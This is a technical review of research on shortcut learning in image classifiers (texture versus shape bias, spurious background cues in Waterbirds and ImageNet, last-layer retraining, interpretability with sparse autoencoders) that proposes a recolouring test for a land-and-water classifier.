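| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference depends on the training images. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings and trained a ResNet-50 on the altered images, the network's share of shape answers rose to 81%.

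#### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to both the images and the way people answered:

- The texture carries colour and small pieces of shape with it. The texture for "bottle", for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side.
- The texture fills the background as well as the object, so it covers more of the picture than the shape does.
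- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They also argue that a conflict between cues shows which one is more prominent, which may not be the one the network depends on in ordinary photographs. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained, using 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

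The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unedited photographs:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

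Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape. This reliance isn't a fixed property of the design either, because better training more than doubles the accuracy the model keeps when local shape is disrupted.

However, the edits aren't equally strong. When Burgert and colleagues measured their effects on ImageNet photographs, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. The 80% figure therefore comes from images that still had about half of their texture. If the filter had removed as much texture as the shuffle removed shape, accuracy might have fallen much further.

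Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the pieces meet. The pieces in a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to using areas 33 pixels wide had the right answer among its top five for 86.4% of ordinary ImageNet images, against 92.9% for a ResNet-50. Pieces of this size evidently contain much of the information needed to classify a photograph. A normal ResNet-50 may depend on larger structures, but the artificial edges could also account for some of its fall to 28%.

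The 92% for colour is weak evidence about GIC. The 16 categories are objects such as cars, chairs and clocks, which come in many colours, whereas water and forest each have a typical range. Burgert and colleagues also tested networks trained on aerial photographs, where the classes are often types of land cover. Compared with networks for ordinary photographs, these networks lost substantially more accuracy when texture was reduced and depended less on local shape. Removing colour also lowered their accuracy noticeably. A classifier of land and water backgrounds may be more like these networks than like a classifier of chairs, although GIC's scenes are photographed from the ground.

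#### Are the cues recognisable at all?

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name the shapes or textures in images from the original experiment and from a new set. On the original images, chance-corrected agreement between people was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. If people can't tell what a texture is supposed to be, a network's failure to name it is hard to interpret.

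The usual score also leaves out answers that match neither cue. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet networks choose from all their labels, the top answer matched the shape on 4% of the images and the texture on 21%, so the score ignored the other three-quarters. Restricting the networks to the categories in the experiment raised the figures to 20% and 30%. By these averages, the restriction lowered texture's share of the matching answers from about 84% to 60%.

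Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the original cue-conflict images from 6,000 images in 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, are recognisable by shape, and the other ten, such as brain coral, by texture. Each image shows only one of the two cues. A network scores 1 for an image if it ranks the right label first among all its labels, 1/2 if it ranks it second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The texture preference is the average score on texture images divided by the sum of the average scores on texture and shape images. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images.

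This supports the objection that the original images exaggerated the preference for texture. But Kim and colleagues selected categories whose cues people and networks could recognise clearly, and they aimed to make shape and texture equally informative. A score close to one half may partly reflect that selection. Showing the cues separately also measures what a network can do with each one alone. A network that can recognise brain coral from its texture might still rely on shape when both are available.

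The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. A ResNet-50 can classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, lose only a fifth of its accuracy when a filter halves the texture, and recognise about as much from shape alone as from texture alone. A test of GIC has to specify which of these behaviours it measures.

### A recolouring test for land and water

GIC may be recognising water or responding to colour when it labels a scene. Earlier experiments provide parts of a test to distinguish the two. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* (2020) compares images in their normal colours, in greyscale and in the wrong colours, which separates the effect of missing colour from that of misleading colour. *The Shape of Events* (2026) rotates the hue of ImageNet photographs in steps of 36 degrees and measures accuracy at each step. Rotating the hue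 of only the sky could show whether GIC's score for "water" peaks when the sky is blue.

The test needs four kinds of scene:

- **Blue sky over dry land:** a brown field with no water, under a sky that fills much of the picture.
- **The same sky turned grey:** an edited copy in which only the sky loses its colour, while its brightness and clouds stay the same.
- **A green pond:** a photograph in which the pond is large enough that nobody would call the scene land.
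- **A grey sea:** a blue sea with its colour removed, along with some photographs of seas that were grey to begin with.

If GIC relies on colour, it may count blue as evidence of water or green as evidence of land. These two rules would produce different errors. GIC may also recognise water but treat blue as additional evidence for it. The predictions are:

| What GIC responds to | Blue sky, dry land | Same sky turned grey | Green pond | Grey sea |
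|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water of any colour | Land | Land | Water | Water |
| Water, with blue as extra evidence | Often water | Land | Water | Water |
| Blue areas | Water | Land | Land | Land |
| Lack of green | Water | Water | Land | Water |

Turning the sky grey shows whether GIC uses the sky's colour. If the answer switches from "water" to "land", the colour affected the answer in that scene. But a classifier that responds only to blue and one that recognises water partly by using blue would both switch, so this result alone would not refute Han and Zou. The pond and the sea show whether GIC answers "water" when there is water but no blue. If it labelled both "water", it would have to be using something besides blue, and the lack of green couldn't explain its answer on the pond.

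GIC might label a green pond "land" for reasons other than its colour, such as the reflections of trees on its surface. Editing a copy of the image to make the water blue would test whether colour matters. If the label changes to "water", the green colour contributed to the error. If the label is still "land", something else about the pond is probably responsible.

#### Controls for the test

Editing only the disputed errors, the land scenes that GIC labelled "water", can make the sky seem more important to GIC than it is. Suppose there are 100 of these scenes and 60 switch to "land" when the sky is made grey. Many of them may lie near the decision boundary, where an edit that nudges GIC's scores at random could also switch the label. Since all 100 started with the wrong label, any switch would be to the right one.

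A control edit shows how many labels switch when a different part of the image changes. The control could leave the sky blue and change the colour of the field by a similar amount, for instance from brown to a reddish brown. If this switches the label on 15 of the 100 scenes, the grey sky has an effect of its own, but if it switches 55, the first result is very little evidence that the classifier uses blue.

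The test should also add blue to land scenes that GIC labelled correctly under grey skies. A classifier might label an image "water" whenever it contains either blue or ripples. Removing the blue from a lake would not change the label, because the ripples are still there, but adding a blue sky to a dry field would change its label to "water". Someone who only removed blue from lakes would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use it.

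GIC's output may also depend on the bird in the foreground, so every version of a scene needs the same bird in the same place. Repeating the test with a landbird and a waterbird would show whether the effect of the sky depends on the type of bird. Leaving the birds out would be simpler, but GIC's network was fine-tuned on pictures that all contain a bird.

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published this test for GIC or a similar classifier of land and water. In the closest experiment, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* trained bird classifiers on Waterbirds images with the colour removed from the backgrounds. The result shows that colour makes a background easier to learn as a shortcut, but it doesn't show what an already trained land-and-water classifier would do if the sky changed colour.

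The test would need only a trained copy of GIC, a few hundred photographs with the sky or water outlined, and ordinary image-editing software. Han and Zou have published the code for GIC.

### Artefacts, unfamiliar images and mixed cues

Recolouring a sky disturbs an image less than pasting an object onto a new background, but it can still leave traces. If the outline of the sky is slightly wrong, a blue fringe remains around the treetops or the edge of the field turns grey. Changing the sky to a different shade of blue with the same outline would produce similar faults without removing the blue. Any effect that appears in both versions must come from the editing or from the classifier's sensitivity to the exact shade.

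An edited image may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, and the network's output may then reveal little about how it classifies normal scenes. *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition* notes that colour negatives differ more from normal images than wrongly coloured ones do. Grey skies and seas are common, so they make better test images than a purple lake, but a grey sky above a field with sharp, sunlit shadows is still odd. Unedited photographs of the same place on clear and overcast days would avoid this problem, but the light on the ground would change along with the sky.

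Image generators can make edits look more natural, but they give less control over what changes. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors follow correlations in their own training data, so that "even minor edits can produce spurious changes". If someone asks for an overcast sky, the editor might also add puddles to the field, which would ruin a test of water recognition. Xiao and colleagues avoided using neural networks to fill gaps in their pictures because a network repairing a flower might add an insect. Bersch and colleagues did use such a network, but a person supervised each repair because automatic repairs often left parts of the object behind or repeated textures. For the sky, changing the colour within a fixed outline is safer because every pixel outside the outline stays the same.

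The hardest problem is that cues overlap. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits only reduce a cue and that shape, texture and colour can't be fully separated. Kim and colleagues also couldn't remove every impression of shape from their texture images. Colour also overlaps with content. A grey sky looks overcast, so the edit changes the apparent weather as well as the colour. A small lake without its colour may look like wet concrete. If GIC classifies it as "land", that could mean that GIC relies on blue, or that the edit has removed information anyone would need to recognise the lake. Showing the edited pictures to people who haven't seen the originals would help separate these cases. Any lake they no longer recognise as water should be left out of the test.

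## Features and shortcuts that leave no trace in the errors

An edit can only test a cue that someone already suspects, and most suspicions come from looking at errors. But errors can mislead. A network that often mistakes gulls for landbirds may still have learned features that identify gulls very well, and a classifier that makes no errors on a class may depend on a shortcut that works on every test image.

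### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by ERM. They then replaced its last layer with a newly trained one and left the rest of the network unchanged. To train the new layer, they used every validation image in the smallest group and randomly drew the same number from each of the other groups. In the resulting set of 532 images, the background did not predict the type of bird. They trained the new layer ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights.

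| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original last layer | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Retrained last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

On Waterbirds, the worst group's error rate fell from 25.1% to 7.1%, although the network computed the same features as before. Most of the original errors therefore reflected how the last layer weighted those features. The network had misclassified some gulls even though it computed features it could have used to recognise them.

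The new layer also learned from equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, so part of the gain could come from losing a general lean towards "landbird". Another experiment suggests that this part is small. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them both on ordinary images and on birds against plain grey, without retraining the last layer:

| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, birds on grey |
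|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly, but 94.0% after the backgrounds were removed. Any bias towards "landbird" remained on the grey images but had little effect on accuracy.

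The network in the last row was trained only on birds against grey, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as that of the network trained on the 95% correlation. Its worst group may have been a different one, and its errors may simply have come from the unfamiliar real scenes. A worst-group accuracy of 75% therefore doesn't by itself show that a classifier has learned the training correlation.

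Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a whole Waterbirds picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. As a made-up example, if a gull adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird", even though it responded correctly to the gull. Retraining changes how much each part counts.

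#### When retraining fails

Sometimes the errors do mean that the network lacks the feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images whose bottom half showed the real class and whose top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 as a shortcut. When the shortcut held in every training image, the networks' accuracy was 0% on the group they classified worst. A new last layer could still identify the real class accurately when the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When 1% of the training images broke the shortcut, the new layer identified cars and trucks as well.

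*Peel, Don't Whack* reports a similar contrast. One network learned from scratch to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four added shortcuts, such as a colour tint and a border, and its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Retraining only the last layer on edited images, in which the shortcuts no longer predicted the label, raised this to 19.0%, while retraining the whole network raised it to 71.3%. For a pretrained network on a version of Waterbirds, retraining only the last layer gave 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The errors of both original networks would look like reliance on shortcuts, but only the pretrained network had already learned most of the features it needed.

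An ImageNet network's preference for texture lies partly in its last layer, but retraining that layer didn't remove most of it. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on pictures with altered textures, the network's share of shape answers on the cue-conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Geirhos and colleagues reached 81% by training a whole network on such pictures.

Successful retraining also wouldn't show what the new layer detects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained to detect a concept inside a network are often accurate while relying heavily on things merely correlated with it. If someone retrained GIC's layer on true background labels and it became very accurate, it might still be detecting blue rather than water, unless the new images also removed the correlation between water and colour.

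### Bird and background in the same numbers

If a network represents both the bird and the background, removing the background features might leave it able to classify by the bird alone. Darbinyan and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. The network summarises each image as 2,048 numbers. They measured how strongly each number depended on pixels inside and outside the bird's outline, then trained a single layer on only the numbers that depended most on the bird.

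This helped, but not by much. They next trained a linear transformation to sort the information into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. This required background labels for the training images:

| What the single layer received | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 numbers | 60.2% |
| The 100 numbers most dependent on the bird | 67.7% |
| The bird part after the transformation | 78.7% |
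| The same part, reduced to its 20 main directions | 81.7% |
| All 2,048 numbers, with bird and background unrelated in training | 82.9% |

Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that many of the numbers carry some of both kinds of information. The degree of mixing varies between networks. With features from DINOv2, discarding the numbers that seemed to depend on the background made the results worse.

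A small example shows how entanglement affects a single-layer classifier like GIC's. Let a be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let b be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Suppose the network provides only two numbers, z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b. Their sum is 2a, which depends only on the background, so a layer with equal weights would classify backgrounds perfectly. But a layer that used only z₁ would also classify the background correctly in most training images, where the bird and background match and z₁ is +2 or −2. When they don't match, z₁ is 0 and doesn't determine the background.

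The layer that uses z₁ may therefore label a forest "water" because there is a gull in front of it. Its errors would fall on mismatched images, even though z₁ and z₂ together contain enough information to classify them correctly. Such errors reveal how the layer weights its features, which can depend on details of training. Darbinyan and colleagues note that different ways of fitting a linear layer to the same features can produce drastically different solutions, some with better worst-group accuracy. Two such layers might therefore classify a blue land scene differently from the same features.

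This kind of entanglement is a more direct concern for GIC on CelebA than on Waterbirds, because Han and Zou used the ImageNet network unchanged for CelebA but trained it further before using it for Waterbirds.

### A bird feeder without a hummingbird

A shortcut produces no errors on images where it gives the right answer. Many photographs of hummingbirds show them at a feeder. If every test photograph with a feeder also contains a hummingbird, a classifier that answers "hummingbird" whenever it detects a feeder will be right each time, and none of the images it misclassifies will contain a feeder.

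Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for shortcuts like this across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They began with a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, because images generated from such networks tend to be recognisable. The score for a class is a sum of 2,048 numbers, each multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. For every class, they found the main ways in which these products vary among the training images, using principal component analysis. This let them rewrite the score as

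score = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + constant

where each α is the contribution of one component for image x. For "hummingbird", one of the components with the largest variation corresponded to the feeder, which was visible in about 15% of the training images.

They then started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a fixed limit, to increase one component as much as possible. If the result showed a feeder but no bird, and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder alone was probably enough to produce the label. One researcher looked at ten components for each class, along with the training images that activated them most and heatmaps of the relevant areas, which took about 45 seconds per class. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

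To confirm these shortcuts on real photographs, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million images for ones that had a high value on the component but didn't contain the object. The networks classified graffiti with no train in sight as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". They also classified photographs of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class.

#### How strongly the cues affect other networks

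The team used these photographs to build a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 images for each of 100 cues. A classifier's score for each class is an AUC, the chance that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A classifier that ignored the cue should score close to 1.

| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
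|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| EVA-G | Larger mixed collection, then ImageNet | 89.8% | 0.919 |

ConvNeXt-L gave the cue a higher probability than the real object in about a fifth of such comparisons. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, helped. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that feeders, flags and eucalyptus have their own classes there, so the model should no longer treat them as evidence for something else. VOLO-D5 and the pretrained ConvNeXt-L have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet but different AUCs, so nobody could have predicted the difference from accuracy alone.

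Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen networks mislabeled it, so the test set consists of unusually misleading pictures. The scores therefore don't measure how often a feeder misleads a classifier in general. The selection also makes the four networks, including the one used in the search, look worse. But a similar ResNet-50 from earlier work by Singla and Feizi scored only 0.651, even though it played no part in the selection.

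The name of a cue can also be too specific. Many of the photographs the search returned for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, as did the image generated from the component. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers. The network may therefore respond to something red and flower-like, and a plain green feeder might not have the same effect. The same uncertainty arose with water and blue, but ordinary test images would never have revealed this cue.

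Neuhaus and colleagues also removed the cues from the network's calculation by setting the positive contribution of each spurious component to zero. This raised the first network's AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Some of the new errors were on classes such as "puck", where cropping had often removed the object from the picture. The network had been classifying those images correctly because of the surroundings.

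### Ranking correct predictions by the cue

Moayeri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, measure the effect of such cues without collecting new photographs. Annotators looked at the five most important internal features for each ImageNet class in another attack-resistant ResNet-50, and marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and feature as spurious. These cover 357 classes. An image's spuriosity for its class is the average, over the spurious features, of

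(activation − class mean) / class standard deviation

where the activation is how strongly the feature responds to the image. Among otters, the images at the top of the ranking show a lot of water and those at the bottom show otters on land.

They then compared accuracy on the ten validation images in each class where the cue was strongest and the ten where it was weakest. All 89 models did worse when the cue was weak, by about 10 to 30 percentage points. The gaps differed more between classes than between models, and any two models tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the gaps depend far more on the training data than on how a model learns from them.

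However, every model was tested on the same 20 images per class, so one badly framed photo of an otter on land would widen the gap for all of them. Part of the correlation may come from such difficult pictures. A retraining experiment is better evidence for the role of the cues. Moayeri and colleagues retrained the last layers of five models on the 100 training images per class with the lowest spuriosity. This reduced the gap to below five points and lowered accuracy by one to three points. Retraining on 100 random images per class didn't close the gap.

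In 15.7% of the classes, models were less accurate when the cue was prominent. For "car wheel", where the cue is the body of a car, accuracy was 54.2 points lower. A car body is also evidence for several car classes, and some of these pictures show a whole car with the label "car wheel". Someone looking at the errors would see many cars and might guess that cars confuse the classifier. They would miss that the classifier also uses a car body as evidence for "car wheel", because in these pictures it is stronger evidence for another class.

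The ranking works only if the cue varies between photographs. If every validation photograph of an otter contained water, the lowest ten would too, and the gap could be small even if a model relied heavily on water.

### Finding cues in the weights

Păduraru, Bărbălau and colleagues (2024), in *WASP*, look for shortcuts without needing images in which the shortcuts fail. They use CLIP, which represents images and phrases in the same space. They set each class's initial weights in the last layer to CLIP's representation of the class name, such as "fire truck", and then train the layer on images in the usual way. If firefighters often appear beside fire trucks in those images, the weights for "fire truck" will drift towards the representation of "firemen".

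The method collects phrases from automatic captions of the training images and removes those that name or describe a class. It scores each remaining phrase c for class k as

s(k, c) = wₖ · c − the smallest value of w · c over all classes

where wₖ is the trained list of weights for class k and c is CLIP's representation of the phrase. A phrase scores highly if it fits this class much better than it fits the class it suits least. On Waterbirds, the top phrases for "landbird" include "forest", "bamboo" and "grass", and those for "waterbird" include "water", "lake", "boat" and "pond".

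Păduraru and colleagues also removed every minority-group image from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background always matched the class. An ordinary last layer then had a worst-group accuracy of 43.2%. Penalising weights that favoured one class on the phrases WASP had found raised this to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% for randomly chosen phrases. On CelebA the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%, so identifying a cue isn't always enough to remove its influence.

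For ImageNet, they tested three of the suggested cues on generated pictures, 1,000 for each description. CLIP, with its last layers trained on ImageNet, correctly classified all the pictures of a peafowl alone. When firemen stood beside the bird, CLIP classified 5.3% of the pictures as "peafowl" and 93.4% as "fire truck", although none contained a fire truck. People in a scene might make a bird harder to recognise for many reasons, but they would not usually make it look like a fire truck. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 that was not involved in the search also fell, from 100% to 30.1%, when the firemen were added.

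WASP couldn't be applied to GIC as it stands, because GIC's ResNet-50 doesn't represent images and words in a shared space. Even for a classifier built on CLIP, WASP outputs phrases, and "lake" would be as ambiguous as it is in Domino's captions. The phrases are best treated as possible shortcuts to test by editing images, as with the peafowl.

### Removing one shortcut can expose another

If an edit confirms a shortcut and retraining removes it, the next set of errors may have a different cause. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* with UrbanCars, a set of composite images for testing whether a classifier can tell city cars from country cars. Each image also has a city or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time.

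The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both of them fail to match. GroupDRO, the method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss, received labels for only one of the two cues:

| Training | Only the background is unusual | Only the object is unusual | Both are unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
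| GroupDRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

After training with background labels, someone comparing groups would find that the classifier now had serious trouble with city cars beside cows. ERM also used the cows as a shortcut, though someone making this comparison might think the new method had created it.

*Peel, Don't Whack* again explains this by adding up evidence. Suppose the car contributes 2, the background 3 and the object 2.5, with each added if it points to the right answer and subtracted if it doesn't. When only the object is unusual, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 and the answer is correct. If retraining removes the background's influence, the total becomes 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 and the answer is wrong, even though the object has the same influence as before.

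The same work tested this on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second shortcut. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. These results fit the explanation but don't prove that the object's influence stayed constant in the UrbanCars networks. Training with background labels may also have made those networks depend more on the object.

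A network's errors can point to different cues at neighbouring stages of the same training run. After one pass through the UrbanCars training set, an ERM network's answers matched the background on 83% of the validation images and the object on 61%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. The results of *Just Train Twice*, which treats an early network's errors as minority images, therefore depended on when the first network stopped. Stopping after one pass reduced the problem with backgrounds and worsened the one with objects, while stopping after two did the reverse.

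Editing one shortcut in an image can also fail to reveal it when the classifier uses several. *Peel, Don't Whack* added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog experiment, for a total of eight. Changing one of them rarely changed the label because the other seven still supported it. A test that counted changed labels found none of them in three of five runs, but a test that measured changes in the score found all eight.

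#### A watermark missing from the test set

Li and colleagues also found a real shortcut in ImageNet that produces misleading errors. Many of the training images for "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, but none of the validation images do. A ResNet-50 got only 48% of the validation cartons right, compared with 76% across all classes. Someone inspecting the failures would see ordinary cardboard boxes, without the watermark that would point to the shortcut.

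When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation image, the network's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points, while its overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability it assigned to "carton" across all images rose by 7.6 points, from less than 0.1%. The watermark also covers part of the picture, so the shortcut may not explain all of the fall in overall accuracy. The rise for cartons is harder to explain without the shortcut, because a mark across a box should make it harder to recognise.

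### Checking a cue inside the network

If a network uses graffiti as evidence for a freight car, some part of it should respond to graffiti and raise the score for "freight car". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) looked for such parts in a vision transformer, using seven classes for which Neuhaus and colleagues had reported shortcuts.

The method uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal state at each layer as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. These features are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. The researchers worked backwards from the score for a class to estimate which features in each layer contributed most to it. In a picture of a freight car, a late-layer feature for freight cars drew on three features from earlier layers, which they identified as graffiti, containers and wheels.

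They traced one image for each of the seven classes, found the feature that matched the known cue, and suppressed it. The average AUC for telling real objects from cues rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The correction by Neuhaus and colleagues, which analyses all the training images of a class, reached an AUC of 0.917. This is good evidence that the network used these features, since suppressing them made it less likely to mistake the cue for the object and had almost no effect on its overall accuracy.

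The features' names are less certain, because people chose them by looking at the images and areas where each feature was most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the area where a feature is active is often not what causes the activity. A feature that seemed to detect an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose, and a "graffiti" feature could depend on the flat metal surface under the paint.

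A negative result would also be hard to interpret. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that blurring the areas picked out by a feature weakened a classifier's evidence more than blurring random areas did. Suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect and never changed the predicted class, apparently because the evidence was spread over several features and enough remained when one was removed.

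The transformer study also traced how the network recognises a Granny Smith apple. Features for green were prominent in the early layers, features for round shapes appeared later, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths then combined the two, so colour was part of how the network recognised the content. GIC's network might recognise water in a similar way, through an internal feature for lakes that draws on blue, ripples and a shoreline. Suppressing the blue feature and testing the network on grey seas and green ponds would show how much of its response to water remains.
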